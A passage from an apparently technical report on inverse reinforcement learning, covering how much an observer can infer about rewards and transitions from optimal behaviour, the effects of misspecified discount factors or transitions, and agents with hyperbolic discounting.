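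Transition rewards are the hardest kind to infer, but when the observer already knows them, they reveal much more about the transitions than other kinds do. To test whether staying in A succeeds 80% or 90% of the time, let that action earn 1 if the agent lands in A and −4 if it lands in B, with all other rewards zero. The action's average reward is 0 at 80%, so the agent is indifferent, and 0.5 at 90%, so it prefers to stay. The observer can use tests like this to find the probabilities for every action in every state with at least two actions. If a state has only one action, that action's probabilities can stay unknown, but only if a bonus for visiting the state would never change which actions are best.

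An observer learns the least when rewards depend only on the state. In a process with two states, the better state is always the one with the higher reward, so the agent picks the action more likely to lead there. The observer therefore can't distinguish a switch that works 51% of the time from one that always works. For larger processes, Batra gives a finite test but no general formula. The test compares Ng and Russell's inequalities for every policy under the two transition structures.

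Real observers see only a few tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures what an observer learns about the environment from one optimal policy for one known state-only reward. The observer starts with a uniform prior over all transition structures. If the reward is not constant, the policy provides exactly $n \log_2 k$ bits of information.

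The argument is that swapping the labels of two actions in a state turns an environment where the first is best into one where the second is best. Each of the $k^n$ deterministic policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have probability zero, so each share is $1/k^n$, and learning which policy is optimal leaves that fraction of the possibilities. The result also holds for finite tasks, for average reward, and for any prior that doesn't change when the actions are relabelled.

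This is the most a deterministic policy can convey, but it isn't much. It comes to 2 bits for a process with two states and two actions, and about 332 bits for one with 100 states and 10 actions, which has 99,000 unknown probabilities. To learn this much, the observer also has to know the reward. With two states, an observer who thinks A and B equally likely to be the better one gets only 1 bit, because the agent's two choices must both favour the same state but the observer can't tell which.

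### When the observer assumes the wrong values

An observer who doesn't know the transitions or the discount factor will usually assume something about them. Suppose the observer uses $P$ and $\gamma$ when the real ones are $\tilde P$ and $\tilde\gamma$. Potential shaping that the observer considers harmless then leaves behind an extra reward of

$$\sum_{s'} \big[\gamma P(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde\gamma \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s')$$

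on top of the shaping that really would be harmless. The potential $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, so even a tiny error in $P$ or $\gamma$ can leave an extra reward that outweighs everything else.

Suppose an exactly optimal agent in the two-state process has $\gamma = 0.89$ and receives a reward of 1 for each step begun in B. It goes to B and stays there. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ could infer a reward of 0 for staying in A, −90 for moving to B, 11 for staying in B and 101 for leaving it. This is the true reward after shaping with a potential of −100 in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it makes the agent's behaviour optimal, since staying in B forever is worth 110 and moving there from A is worth $-90 + 99 = 9$. With the real discount factor, staying in B forever is worth only 100, less than the 101 from leaving at once for good, and moving there from A is worth −1, less than the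 0 from staying in A. The optimal policy for the inferred reward is then to go to A and stay there, which is the opposite of what the agent does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen almost everywhere. They measure error with a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the two rewards have nothing to do with each other. They show that an observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in either of these cases:

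- **Wrong discount factor.** The assumed and real discount factors differ by any amount, shaping with the model's own discount factor doesn't change the behaviour it predicts, and in at least one state the actions have different outcome probabilities.
- **Wrong transitions.** The assumed and real transition probabilities differ for at least one action in one state, and redistribution over next states doesn't change the behaviour that the model predicts.

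Both kinds of demonstrator in this report meet the conditions on behaviour. The limit is 0.5 because, if two agents whose rewards rank policies in opposite orders behave identically, any single guess must be at least 0.5 away from one of their rewards. Judging the error with the agent's real discount factor instead of the assumed one doesn't help, because the rewards that the observer can't tell apart then include opposites, as in the example.

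A small error in $\gamma$ seems dangerous mainly when the observer has no good reason to prefer one fitting reward to another. The theorems are about the worst case, and they allow any transition reward. The reward in the example reaches 101, while the choices to be explained differ in value by less than 1, so an observer who prefers small rewards would never pick it. Assuming a state-only reward would also prevent the problem. If the agent were entropy-regularised with $\lambda = 1$, an observer who made the same mistake about $\gamma$ but assumed a state-only reward would infer that B earns 0.99 more than A instead of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may help, but point out that the true reward then has to be among those that remain.

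The same mathematics applies when an observer knows the agent's discount factor but wants to plan with a different one, perhaps to help an impatient person act more patiently. Skalse and Abate prove in their longer paper that two rewards can both fit the impatient behaviour yet rank policies in opposite orders under the new discount factor, no matter how close it is to the old one.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

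Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+ct)$ for some positive $c$, instead of by $\gamma^t$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with the example of a gym. Buying a membership earns −1, exercising earns −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards earns 30, and going home earns 0.

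With $c = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the outset, so it beats going home. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every situation. "Optimal" therefore no longer has a single meaning, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A **resolute** agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
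- A **naive** agent replans at every step without expecting to change its mind. It buys the membership, then goes home.
- A **sophisticated** agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

An observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the naive agent enjoys paying for gym memberships.

An observer who knows the discount function and the kind of agent avoids this mistake, but the reward is still ambiguous. Skalse and Abate study randomising versions of the three agents, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to changes that shift the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. This again leaves one free number per state, but there is no simple formula for the resulting reward, so the observer has to compute it backwards from the end of the task.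 We still lack an exact description for resolute agents, partly because their behaviour can depend on the time as well as the state.

This ambiguity matters if the observer wants to plan for the person with exponential discounting, which would avoid the reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent can influence its chance of reaching at least one state before the end, and $\gamma$ differs from the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away, then every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under $\gamma$. For the gym agent that weight is 1/2. Choosing $\gamma = 1/2$ isn't a general solution, because the agent gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3, while exponential discounting gives it 1/4, and that difference causes the same problem in some environments.

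The observer also rarely knows what kind of agent they are watching. Someone who never joins a gym may dislike exercise, or may like its benefits but expect to lose their resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer both an agent's reward and its degree of rationality from behaviour alone, even by watching it in many environments and favouring simple explanations. The main reply is that, by the same reasoning, physicists couldn't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions.
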